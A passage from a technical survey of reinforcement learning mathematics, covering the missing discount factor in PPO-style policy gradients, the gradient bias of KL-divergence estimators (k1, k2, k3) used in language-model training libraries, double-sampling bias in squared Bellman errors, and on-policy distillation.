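In the most direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested PPO against a variant they built, DisPPO. PPO discounts the critic but not the policy update ($\gamma_C < 1$, $\gamma_A = 1$). DisPPO differs only in multiplying each sample's term in the clipped objective by $\gamma^t$. They scored both by discounted return, the objective for which the theorem prescribes this factor, so the comparison should have favoured DisPPO.

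The experiments were careful. Each curve averages 30 runs, and Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each algorithm on each task. They included the time step in the state because episodes stopped after 1,000 steps and the state would not otherwise show how many remained. They left out generalised advantage estimation, a common way of blending estimates over several steps, because its extra parameter acts much like a second discount.

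PPO beat DisPPO in 8 of 12 tasks. The tasks used only two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, at several discount factors each, so the number 12 overstates their variety. Four other robots did not suit a later part of the study, mostly because their episodes ended too early.

DisPPO probably lost partly because it neglects late data, which is also why Thomas did not recommend the factor for general use. A batch held 2,048 steps, about two full episodes, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ DisPPO's policy update depended almost entirely on about 120 of them. This wastes useful data for a running robot, because step 800 looks much like step 30 and the same movements are good at both.

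### Do the late data improve the features?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that data from late steps help by training the lower layers of the network, whose outputs serve as features for the last layer. To test this, they split PPO's objective using the identity $1 = \gamma^t + (1-\gamma^t)$. The $\gamma^t$ part is DisPPO's objective, and the $1-\gamma^t$ part, which DisPPO leaves out, gives most weight to late steps.

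The third algorithm, AuxPPO, has two output layers on top of shared layers. One output layer chooses the actions and is trained with weight $\gamma^t$. The other is trained with weight $1-\gamma^t$ and never chooses actions. The part of the update that the discount removes can then influence behaviour only through the shared layers.

AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all 8 tasks where PPO had, and in 5 of them it roughly matched PPO by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement unclear for Ant at discounts of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.9, and they conjecture that the acting layer learns too slowly there because its weights are small. They conclude that PPO's advantage comes mainly from better features.

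This is good evidence that the late data work through the shared layers, but slightly weaker evidence that they work by improving features. Before each batch, AuxPPO copies the acting layer's parameters into the other output layer. Because the two layers are identical at that moment and their weights add up to 1, the shared layers receive exactly PPO's gradient. Changing the shared layers also changes the actions directly, so part of the gain could come from PPO's update rather than from more useful features.

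### Rewards that change sign

If late data help because late states resemble early ones, they should do harm when similar states have different rewards. Zhang and colleagues created this situation by reversing the sign of every reward after step $t_0$, the first step at which $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.05. At $\gamma = 0.95$, $t_0$ is 59, so in a 1,000-step episode the first 60 steps keep the original reward and the other 940 have the opposite one, though those 940 carry less than 5% of the weight in the discounted return.

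PPO now performed much worse than both DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks. AuxPPO performed about as well as DisPPO, which suggests that any direct influence the late data had on its actions through the shared layers did little harm.

The worst-policy example of Nota and Thomas works by the same mechanism, in which later decisions outweigh the ones that matter for the discounted objective. Here the mechanism seriously harmed the performance of neural networks on standard simulated robots, although the rewards were artificial.

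The result also bears on the conjecture by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, both co-authors of this study, that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid the problem. The policy received the time step as an input, so in principle it could have learned one behaviour before the flip and another after it. A tabular policy with exact updates and enough weight on every state would do so. But the network had two hidden layers of 64 units and received the time as a number between 0 and 1, so in the example above it would have had to change its behaviour sharply at about 0.06. A larger network might manage this, but the conjecture does not hold for every network people might reasonably use.

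### Why a discounted critic helps on an undiscounted goal

When the goal is the undiscounted return, $\gamma^t$ equals 1 and PPO's policy update already has the right weights. Only the critic departs from the theory, and restoring the theory means setting the critic's discount, $\gamma_C$, to 1. Zhang and colleagues tested critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 on six robots. The best value was always below 1, and setting it to 1 usually made performance worse.

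Noise is part of the reason PPO does worse without discounting. Its critic learns from sums of all later rewards, and discounting shrinks the contribution of distant, unpredictable ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the critic on the one-step targets of temporal-difference learning instead. With $\gamma_C = 1$, this version beat the original on four robots, but a discount below 1 still worked better.

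The next experiment reduced the noise further by resetting the simulator to the same state, trying additional actions and averaging the resulting targets. These extra samples did not count towards the training budget. At $\gamma_C = 0.99$ they did roughly no harm, as one would expect. At $\gamma_C = 1$, adding any of them significantly reduced performance in 4 of 6 tasks. The extra targets rely on the critic's predictions for states it has not trained on, so those predictions were probably worse without discounting.

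This suggested a third effect besides bias and variance, namely that values over long horizons may be harder for a network to represent. To isolate it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the discounted critic with a fixed-horizon one, which predicts the undiscounted sum of the next $H$ rewards. Its target for horizon $i$ is the next reward plus the predicted sum for horizon $i-1$ from the next state, so the network needs an output for every horizon up to $H$. They tried one network with exactly $H$ outputs and another that always had 1,024 outputs and used only the $H$-th to train the policy.

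| Change to the critic | Bias | Factor on the variance of the next value | Horizons the shared layers must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $\gamma_C$ | rises | $\gamma_C^2$, so it falls | effectively shorter ones |
| Lower $H$, with $H$ outputs | rises | stays at 1 | only those up to $H$ |
| Lower $H$, with 1,024 outputs | rises | stays at 1 | all those up to 1,024 |

The best horizon was usually shorter than 1,024 when the critic had $H$ outputs, but the longest horizon was almost always among the best when it had 1,024 outputs. Sums over longer horizons usually vary more, so some difference in noise remains even with the factor kept at 1. But that difference is present in both arrangements, and short horizons had an advantage only when they also made the network's task easier. The extra outputs did not seem to hurt performance, since the 1,024-step critic performed about as well as an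 undiscounted critic with a single output.

Zhang and colleagues call this a bias-variance-representation trade-off. To support it, they measured how well 30 random features could fit the exact values of a process with 100 states. The average relative error grew with $\gamma$, even though the calculation involved no sampling noise. They do not claim that a higher $\gamma$ always makes representation harder.

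### Averaging the factor over visits

Methods other than DisPPO can also give states the right weight. The theorem fixes each state's total weight, but not how to divide it among visits. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) uses this freedom to avoid wasting data from late in an episode.

Suppose an agent visits the same state at steps 0 and 100, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Weighting by $\gamma^t$ gives the first visit a weight of 1 and the second 0.37, although both are equally informative about what to do there. The averaging correction gives each visit the mean of the two weights, 0.68. The state's total weight is unchanged, but the estimate is less noisy because it uses both samples fully.

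Averaged over many episodes, the correction for state $s$ is proportional to

$$c(s) = \frac{\mu_\gamma(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_\gamma$ are the undiscounted and discounted shares of visits from the previous section, now under the current policy. Multiplying ordinary samples by $c(s)$ therefore recovers the discounted gradient, up to a constant. Che and colleagues prove this for continuing tasks in which the agent keeps returning to every state.

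Counting visits is impractical in a large state space, so they train an additional network by least squares to predict $\gamma^t$ from the state. The best least-squares prediction is the average of $\gamma^t$ over visits to that state, and the policy update uses the network's prediction in place of $\gamma^t$. This adds another network to train, and its errors bring back some bias. The method also relies on states recurring at different time steps. If the state includes the time step, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each state occurs at only one step and the exact average is $\gamma^t$ itself.

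In one small task, the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, cannot tell them apart, and receives opposite rewards for the same action in each. Without a correction for the discount, the update is exactly zero, so the agent never learns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted objective gives the starting state 53% of the weight and the other 47%, which is enough to make one action better. Given exact action values, the agent learned to choose that action with both corrections, and learned faster with averaging. The zero update is a failure only if the discounted return is the real goal, because every policy in this task has an average reward of zero.

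Che and colleagues then checked the weights themselves in a 9 × 9 grid, where they could calculate the discounted state distribution. The learned averages were closer to that distribution than uniform weights or $\gamma^t$ weights were, and they varied less between batches than the $\gamma^t$ weights did.

The benchmark results, averaged over 10 runs for the simulated tasks, were less uniform:

- On four simulated robots, PPO with $\gamma^t$ ended up worse than ordinary PPO, while PPO with averaging matched it.
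- On a real robotic arm, both corrections did slightly better than ordinary PPO.
- On Point Mass and a continuous version of Mountain Car, averaging had a clear advantage over ordinary PPO.
- With a simpler actor-critic, averaging learned faster on CartPole and Mountain Car and made little difference on Acrobot.

The proposed explanation is that averaging helps where discounting changes the state distribution most. Che and colleagues could not measure this change directly on the larger tasks, so they measured the distance between the starting states and the states in the training data, which must be large for the change to be large. The distance was 0.56 for Mountain Car, 0.27 for Point Mass, and 0.06 to 0.10 for three of the four robots. The fourth robot, Swimmer, had a distance of 0.28 but showed no benefit from averaging, so the explanation is incomplete.

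These scores are mainly undiscounted returns, with the discount treated as a setting to tune. Where Che and colleagues also reported discounted returns, the trends were similar.

### Objectives between two discount factors

So far the choice has been between $\gamma^t$ and no outer factor. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, provide a scale between the two. They start from an identity that connects the values at a discount $\gamma$ with those at a higher discount $\gamma'$:

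$$V_{\gamma'}(s) = V_\gamma(s) + (\gamma'-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}V_{\gamma'}(S_t) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

Substituting the equation into itself $K$ times and dropping the remainder gives the expansion of order $K$, which uses only values at the lower discount. For a constant reward of 1, the value is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma' = 0.999$. The first-order expansion gives 190, the second 271 and the tenth about 686. Higher orders have less bias, but each additional term is a noisy estimate.

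Applied to the state weights in the policy update, the expansion replaces the outer factor with

$$w_K(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\min(K,t)}\binom{t}{k}(\gamma'-\gamma)^k\,\gamma^{t-k}.$$

This is a truncated binomial expansion of $(\gamma + (\gamma'-\gamma))^t$. At $K = 0$ it equals $\gamma^t$, the factor in the theorem. With all terms it equals $(\gamma')^t$, so setting $\gamma' = 1$ gives the usual update without an outer factor. Tang and colleagues interpret that update as part of the undiscounted gradient, which agrees with the decomposition given earlier. They add that this interpretation fails if an external time limit ends the episodes, unless the state includes the time.

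Their experiments used simulated robots, undiscounted returns and only 5 runs per curve. Raising PPO's discount from 0.99 to 0.999 generally hurt performance, while mixing in the first-order expansion with a weight of 0.01 generally improved on ordinary PPO. They had tuned the learning rate only for ordinary PPO, which puts the higher discount at a disadvantage. But Zhang and colleagues tuned every setting separately and also found that removing the critic's discount usually hurt performance.

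In another experiment, Tang and colleagues set the outer weights using $K = 100$ and $\gamma' = 0.999$. The omitted terms are negligible in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so the weight is practically $0.999^t$ and falls from 1 to about 0.37 over a full episode. This also generally did better than ordinary PPO, so a mild outer discount helped on tasks similar to those where the full one had hurt. They suggest that late actions deserve less weight because scoring stops at step 1,000. With a critic discount of 0.99, however, this update does not match the discounted gradient at either 0.99 or 0.999.

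### The 2026 experiments

Wang and colleagues began with tabular policies and exact updates. At $\gamma = 0.7$, on a car-rental problem and a 4 × 4 gridworld, the updates with and without the outer factor took different paths to the same best discounted return. They then used a modified gridworld to test their formula for final error. The formula predicted that omitting the factor would multiply the error by 0.791 for one choice of starting states and by 1.083 for another, and the measured ratios approached these numbers.

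They then trained neural networks on CliffWalking and FrozenLake, two 4 × 4 grids, and on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. The corrected version weighted samples by $\gamma^t$ and normalised the weights so that the correction did not simply shrink the steps. The scores were discounted returns over 10 runs.

As $\gamma$ approached 1, the two versions generally learned more alike and the difference between their gradient estimates shrank. The theoretical bounds suggest this pattern, and it also appeared on Acrobot, whose continuous states the theory does not cover. At lower values of $\gamma$, the uncorrected version could learn faster, but on CliffWalking the corrected one sometimes improved faster at first. Each task used a single learning rate, so part of the difference in speed may come from that choice. The experiments also left out the averaging correction, which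 should work well on a small grid because states recur constantly there.

### Scores and the theorem

PPO's 8 wins do not contradict the policy gradient theorem, because DisPPO is not exact gradient ascent either. It uses a learned critic, normalises the advantages, rescales its steps with Adam and makes up to 320 small updates on each batch. The theorem gives the expected direction of a single exact update and does not determine which of two noisy algorithms learns faster. The wins show that, on those robots, the benefit of using all the data outweighed the harm from the bias.

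Results on robots with ordinary rewards are also poor evidence about which objective PPO follows. On those robots, the movements that earn reward early also earn it late, so an update that favoured the undiscounted return could still score well on the discounted one. When flipped rewards separated the two objectives, PPO failed badly on the discounted return, which could not have been predicted from its scores on the same robots with ordinary rewards.

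## Sampled estimators that point to a different objective

The code omits the outer discount factor that appears in the theorem. An update can also go wrong when the code includes the full objective, if the program estimates that objective from samples and then differentiates the estimate. The derivative can be wrong on average even when the estimate is right on average. This error is common in training language models, where it affects the penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself.

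### The derivative of an estimate

Suppose an objective is the average of a quantity $f_\theta(y)$ over outcomes $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces. The parameters then enter twice, through the quantity and through the probabilities of the outcomes, and the product rule gives a term for each:

$$\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,f_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}[f_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)].$$

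Most programs compute derivatives with automatic differentiation, which treats each sampled outcome as a constant because it cannot differentiate through sampling. When applied to the average of $f_\theta$ over a batch, it therefore estimates only the first term, and the second is missing however large the batch is.

This mistake is easy to notice with ordinary rewards. The reward for a given outcome does not depend on $\theta$, so the first term is zero and the second is the policy gradient for a single decision. Code that differentiated only the rewards would get a zero gradient, and the policy would not change. But a penalty computed from the model's own probabilities does depend on $\theta$, so differentiating it produces numbers that can be mistaken for the correct gradient.

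The second term also disappears if the samples come from a fixed distribution, as in supervised learning. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that there is then no derivative of the sampling distribution to omit. StableReinforce, a 2026 method from Thinking Machines Lab, uses such samples because it penalises the divergence from the policy that generated the data to the policy in training.

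### Three estimators of the KL divergence

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is therefore a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Reinforcement learning for such models often aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

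where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's own samples.

There are far too many possible responses to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators, all of them functions of the ratio $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$:

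$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The estimator $k_1$ comes straight from the definition of the divergence. It is unbiased but noisy, and it is often negative although the divergence never is. $k_2$ is never negative, but it is biased. $k_3$ adds $r-1$ to $k_1$. Since $r$ averages 1 under the policy, $k_3$ is also unbiased, and it is never negative. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.1 apart, the standard deviation of a single sample is 20 times the true divergence for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for the other two. The bias of $k_2$ is only 0.2% in this case, but it rises to 25% when the means are 1 apart. Schulman concludes that $k_3$ appears to be strictly better than $k_2$. This conclusion concerns estimating the value of the divergence, which is all that matters when people only monitor it during training.

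In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) worked out what happens when a program differentiates these estimators as losses. The derivations are short because $\nabla r = -r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.

- The derivative of $k_1$ is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Its average is $\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty contributes noise and nothing else.
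- The derivative of $k_2$ is $k_1\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. This is the second term of the product rule for $k_1$, whose first term is zero, so its average is the full gradient of the reverse KL divergence.
- The derivative of $k_3$ is $(1-r)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The 1 averages out, which leaves $-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference model's samples. (Tang and Munos call this one the reverse divergence.)

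Of the three estimators, only the one with a biased value has the right gradient. The gradient of $k_3$ comes entirely from the term $r-1$, which is included to reduce noise. Schulman notes that replacing this term with $\lambda(r-1)$ would leave the average value correct for any $\lambda$. Tang and Munos show that the gradient is then $\lambda$ times that of the forward divergence. With $\lambda = 2$ the penalty is twice as strong, and with $\lambda = -1$ it drives the model away from the reference.

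Suppose there are only two possible responses. The policy gives the first a probability of $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.5$, and the reference model gives it 0.8. The ratio $r$ is then 1.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second.

| Estimator | Values for the two responses | Average value | Derivatives for the two responses | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $-0.470$, $0.916$ | 0.223 | $0.5$, $-0.5$ | 0 |
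| $k_2$ | $0.110$, $0.420$ | 0.265 | $-0.235$, $-0.458$ | $-0.347$ |
| $k_3$ | $0.130$, $0.316$ | 0.223 | $-0.300$, $-0.300$ | $-0.300$ |

The exact divergence is 0.223 and its gradient is $-0.347$. Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so $k_2$ and $k_3$ both raise $p$ towards 0.8. $k_1$ has no effect on average.

### Where the wrong penalty leads

Both KL divergences are zero only when the two models agree, so minimising either one alone leads to the reference model. Once there is also a reward, the two divergences lead to different policies. Suppose the second response in the same example gets a reward of 1 and the first gets a reward of 0. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the second response a probability of 40.5% under the reverse divergence and 44.7% under the forward one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first response still has a probability of 0.018% under the reverse divergence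 and 7.8% under the forward one, more than 400 times as much.

The forward divergence is a reasonable penalty. It penalizes the model for no longer giving any response that the reference model would give. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* treats the direction of the divergence as a design choice. Tang and Munos call the use of $k_3$ as a loss a bug, and they are right about any program documented as using the reverse divergence.

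### Bias, noise and the number of samples

In the two-response example, every sample of $k_3$'s derivative is $-0.300$, so it has no noise, but it has a bias of 0.047. $k_2$'s derivative is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.112 for a single sample. $k_3$ therefore has the smaller typical error with up to five samples, and $k_2$ has the smaller error from six samples on. With 100 samples, the typical error is 0.011 for $k_2$ and 0.047 for $k_3$.

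The low noise is a weak argument for $k_3$, because there are other ways to get it. Subtracting a constant from $k_1$ before multiplying by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ can reduce the noise without changing the average. If the constant is the true divergence, 0.223, both samples give $-0.347$, the exact gradient. The true divergence is unknown in practice, so Tang and Munos suggest using the average of $k_1$ over the other samples in the batch.

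They tested this on a bandit problem, a single choice among 100 actions, where they could compute the exact gradient. As the number of samples grew, the error of the correct gradient estimates kept shrinking, while the errors from using $k_1$ and $k_3$ as losses levelled off. When the goal was only to minimise the reverse divergence, the divergence grew with $k_1$, probably because the noise made the parameters drift, and fell more slowly with $k_3$ than with the correct estimates.

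With a reward added, the correct estimates brought the policy close to the known optimum, and closer with 64 samples per update than with 4. The policy did not reach it exactly, as expected with a constant step size. With $k_3$, the distance to that optimum leveled off at a value that extra samples did not lower. The policy was instead converging to the optimum of the forward-divergence problem, and more samples brought it closer to that optimum.

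### Near the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos then trained language models on 7,500 mathematics prompts, with four samples per gradient estimate. In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model started as a copy of its reference and earned rewards for correct answers. They compared methods by the reward achieved at a given divergence from the reference. Used as a loss, $k_1$ did worst at every penalty strength because it does not restrain the divergence, but $k_3$ and the correct gradient gave similar results. Tang and Munos suspect that the model stayed so close to its reference that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. This is plausible, because the divergences in the two directions agree to second order when the distributions are nearly equal.

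The second experiment started far from the reference. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse divergence on its own samples, a procedure known as on-policy distillation. The correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ reduced it only a little. Estimates that also included each token's effect on later tokens did better still.

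### In the reward or in the loss

A program can also subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating it. The policy gradient then multiplies the estimate by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which produces the second term of the product rule instead of the first. For $k_1$, the second term is the whole gradient, so $k_1$ is correct when used in the reward, even though it is useless in the loss. Kezhao Liu and co-authors (2025) prove that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss have equivalent gradients.

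Early systems trained on human feedback put $k_1$ in the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, instead put $k_3$ in the loss. GRPO became the basis of many systems for training models to reason.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward is the worst of the four combinations, although it looks like a safe compromise. Its average gradient is that of the reverse divergence minus that of the forward one, or $-0.047$ in the example above, about a seventh of the correct value. The gradient can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the reference gives the first response a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.3. As a penalty, $k_3$ is 0.156 for the first response and 0.051 for the second, so training makes the first response even rarer. By contrast, $k_1$ is $-0.511$ for the first response, which amounts to a bonus,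 and $+0.336$ for the second. Because $k_3$ is never negative, it cannot give a bonus to a response that is more probable under the reference than under the policy.

A program can recover the full gradient by using the same estimator in both the loss and the reward. For a single decision, the loss then multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by $1-r$ and the reward multiplies it by $r-1-\log r$. These factors sum to $-\log r$, the same as for $k_2$.

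### Training with each combination

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They set $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and used fresh samples for every update.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient in the two-response example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $-0.347$ (correct) | Stable, with the better scores |
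| $k_3$ in the loss | $-0.300$ | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs, including three of the four values of $\beta$ for Llama |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $-0.047$ | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |

Of the two stable combinations, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, its scores were on average 6.21% higher in mathematics and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training, both in relative terms. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.94%) than in the other subjects (3.65%). In a shorter experiment with Qwen, using $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss at once also scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss.

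It is less clear that the correct gradient explains the gain. Each comparison holds $\beta$ fixed, but the two divergences restrain a model to different degrees at the same $\beta$. A stronger penalty generally lowered scores in these experiments, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best with no penalty, so part of the gain may come from a looser restraint. Shah and colleagues found that $k_3$ in the loss kept the forward divergence lower, as its gradient would suggest, and kept the policy more random, but they state that neither observation explains the gap in performance. Tang and Munos compared methods at equal divergence and found no such gap for a model near its reference.

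Shah and colleagues also suggest that training is likely to be unstable when it follows a direction that is not the gradient of any function, but their results fit this poorly. Using $k_1$ in the loss destabilised training, probably through noise, even though the average update is zero, which is the gradient of a constant. Training with $k_3$ in the loss was stable, although the average update need not be a gradient for responses of several tokens, because it leaves out how each token changes the text that later tokens follow.

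*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar comparison for diffusion language models, which refine a whole response in steps instead of writing it token by token. With $k_1$ in the loss, the estimated divergence fell below zero, although the true divergence cannot be negative, and the gradients grew out of control. With $k_3$ the gradients had large spikes, and with $k_2$ they stayed steady.

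When the samples come from an older version of the policy, none of the four combinations in the table gives the correct gradient on average. Shah and colleagues tested this case with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss stabilised it, even though both give biased gradients.

### Corrections in training reports and libraries

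DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, corrected the estimator in its own training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio $w = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples. The average of $w k_3$ over those samples equals the average of $k_3$ under the current policy. Because $w$ depends on $\theta$ and the sampling distribution no longer does, automatic differentiation produces both terms of the product rule. On fresh samples $w$ equals 1, so the value of the penalty doesn't change, but its derivative gains the missing term $k_3\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. In the two-response example, the average derivative changes from $-0.300$ to $-0.347$.

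The report gives a practical reason for the change. The derivative of plain $k_3$ has an unbounded weight when the policy gives a token a far lower probability than the reference model does. If the policy gives the first response in the example a probability of only 0.01, the correct gradient is $-0.059$, but the average derivative of $k_3$ is $-0.79$. Almost all of this average comes from the 1% of samples that contain the first response, where the derivative is about $-78$. DeepSeek blames such noisy updates for unstable training. It introduced the correction alongside several other stabilising measures, so the size of the correction's own effect is unclear. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

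A code comment in the open-source training library verl notes that $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the right average value but the wrong average gradient. An optional setting keeps the value of $k_3$ but uses the derivative of $k_2$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same combination and points out that the derivative of $k_2$ is itself biased when the samples come from an older policy.

Without this setting, verl also caps $k_3$ at 10, and above the cap the derivative is zero. A token reaches the cap when the reference model gives it about 14 times the policy's probability, so the penalty stops correcting the policy where it has moved furthest from the reference. In the example with a probability of 0.01, this ratio is 80 and the rare samples contribute nothing. The average derivative shrinks to $-0.008$, which makes the penalty 7 times too weak instead of 13 times too strong.

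The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the widely used TRL library, still describes a loss that includes $k_3$. The trainer turns the penalty off by default by setting $\beta$ to 0, and the documentation cites studies that found the penalty unnecessary. Most users therefore never encounter the problem. Those who turn the penalty on can also enable a correction for its bias, which is off by default. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical advice on this kind of training, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the weighted version of $k_3$.

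### Squared Bellman errors

Training a critic can lead to the opposite mistake, in which the derivative is correct but the average is not the intended one. The Bellman error of a state is the gap between its estimated value and the expected one-step target. It is zero in every state when the critic is exactly right, so its square seems a natural loss. From a single transition, a program can compute the sampled error $\delta = R + \gamma V(S') - V(s)$. The average of $\delta$ is the Bellman error up to sign, but squaring comes before averaging here, and

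$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta).$$

The variance depends on the critic's own estimates for the next states. A critic that minimises the left-hand side can therefore reduce its loss by making those estimates more alike, even if this makes them wrong.

Suppose that a starting state leads to state A or state B with equal probability and no reward. A then gives a reward of 1, B gives 0, and the episode ends. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for the starting state, 1 for A and 0 for B. With these values, $\delta$ at the first step is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and the squared errors add up to 0.25 per episode. With values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, both steps have an error of size 0.25, and the squares add up to 0.125, which is the minimum. With more episodes, the critic therefore gets closer to 0.75 and 0.25, even though the rewards after A and B are certain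 and a table could store the correct values.

Temporal-difference learning avoids this bias by treating the target as a constant. Its average update is $\mathbb{E}[\delta]\,\nabla V(s)$. The noise in $\delta$ averages out, so this update is zero at the correct values, though it is not the gradient of any fixed function. Leaving out a derivative therefore removes a bias here, whereas it causes one with the KL penalty.

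To keep a true gradient, a program needs two independent samples of the next state from the same starting point. The product of their errors averages $(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2$, with no variance term. The need for this second sample is known as the double-sampling problem. A simulator that can return to a saved state can supply it, as one did when Zhang and colleagues computed extra targets for PPO's critic. A physical robot usually cannot, and in a large state space recorded data seldom contain the same state twice. Averaging $n$ next states before squaring divides the variance term by $n$. In the example, ten next states per visit would move the estimates for A and B to about 0.955 and 0.045. More data can therefore remove this bias only if the extra samples start from the same state.

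## Token-by-token distillation as a discount of zero

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher, on text that the student generates. The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Its gradient has a simple unbiased estimator, but most implementations deliberately use only part of it. They adjust the probability of each token according to the teacher's score for that token and leave out the scores of all later tokens, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

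### How the teacher scores a response

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from responses that the teacher wrote. It gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them. Reinforcement learning does use the student's own responses, but often with a single reward for each, which doesn't show where a response went wrong. On-policy distillation combines the student's own responses with a score for every token. The student writes a response, and the teacher then computes how probable each token was, given the text before it. The score of token $y_t$ is the log-ratio

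$$\ell_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)}{q(y_t|c_t)},$$

where $c_t$ is the prompt and the response so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $q$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the log-ratio is about 2.3, and training makes the token rarer.

The method became popular partly through Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after supervised training on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that more supervised training would need 9 to 30 times as much computation to get there, depending on how one counts the cost of the teacher's responses. (This is an extrapolation, since the lab did not run the longer supervised training.)

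### The gradient as a sum over pairs of tokens

The whole-sequence divergence is the average of the summed log-ratios, $K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \ell_t]$. By the product rule from the last section, its gradient has two terms. The first averages zero, as it did for $k_1$, so only the second remains:

$$\nabla K = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_u \ell_u\Big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)\Big)\right].$$

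Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of tokens $u$ and $t$. If $u$ comes before $t$, the pair contributes nothing on average, because $\ell_u$ no longer changes when the student picks token $t$, and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages zero over the possible choices. This leaves

$$\nabla K = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)\sum_{u\ge t}\ell_u\right].$$

Each token gets credit for its own log-ratio and for all later ones, because it affects which texts the student goes on to write. The inner sum is a return-to-go, with log-ratios as costs. (Despite the two sums, this has nothing to do with the double-sum objective. It is the ordinary policy gradient for an undiscounted total.)

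Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, place this gradient and common practice on one scale by discounting the return-to-go:

$$G_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{u-t}\ell_u\right].$$

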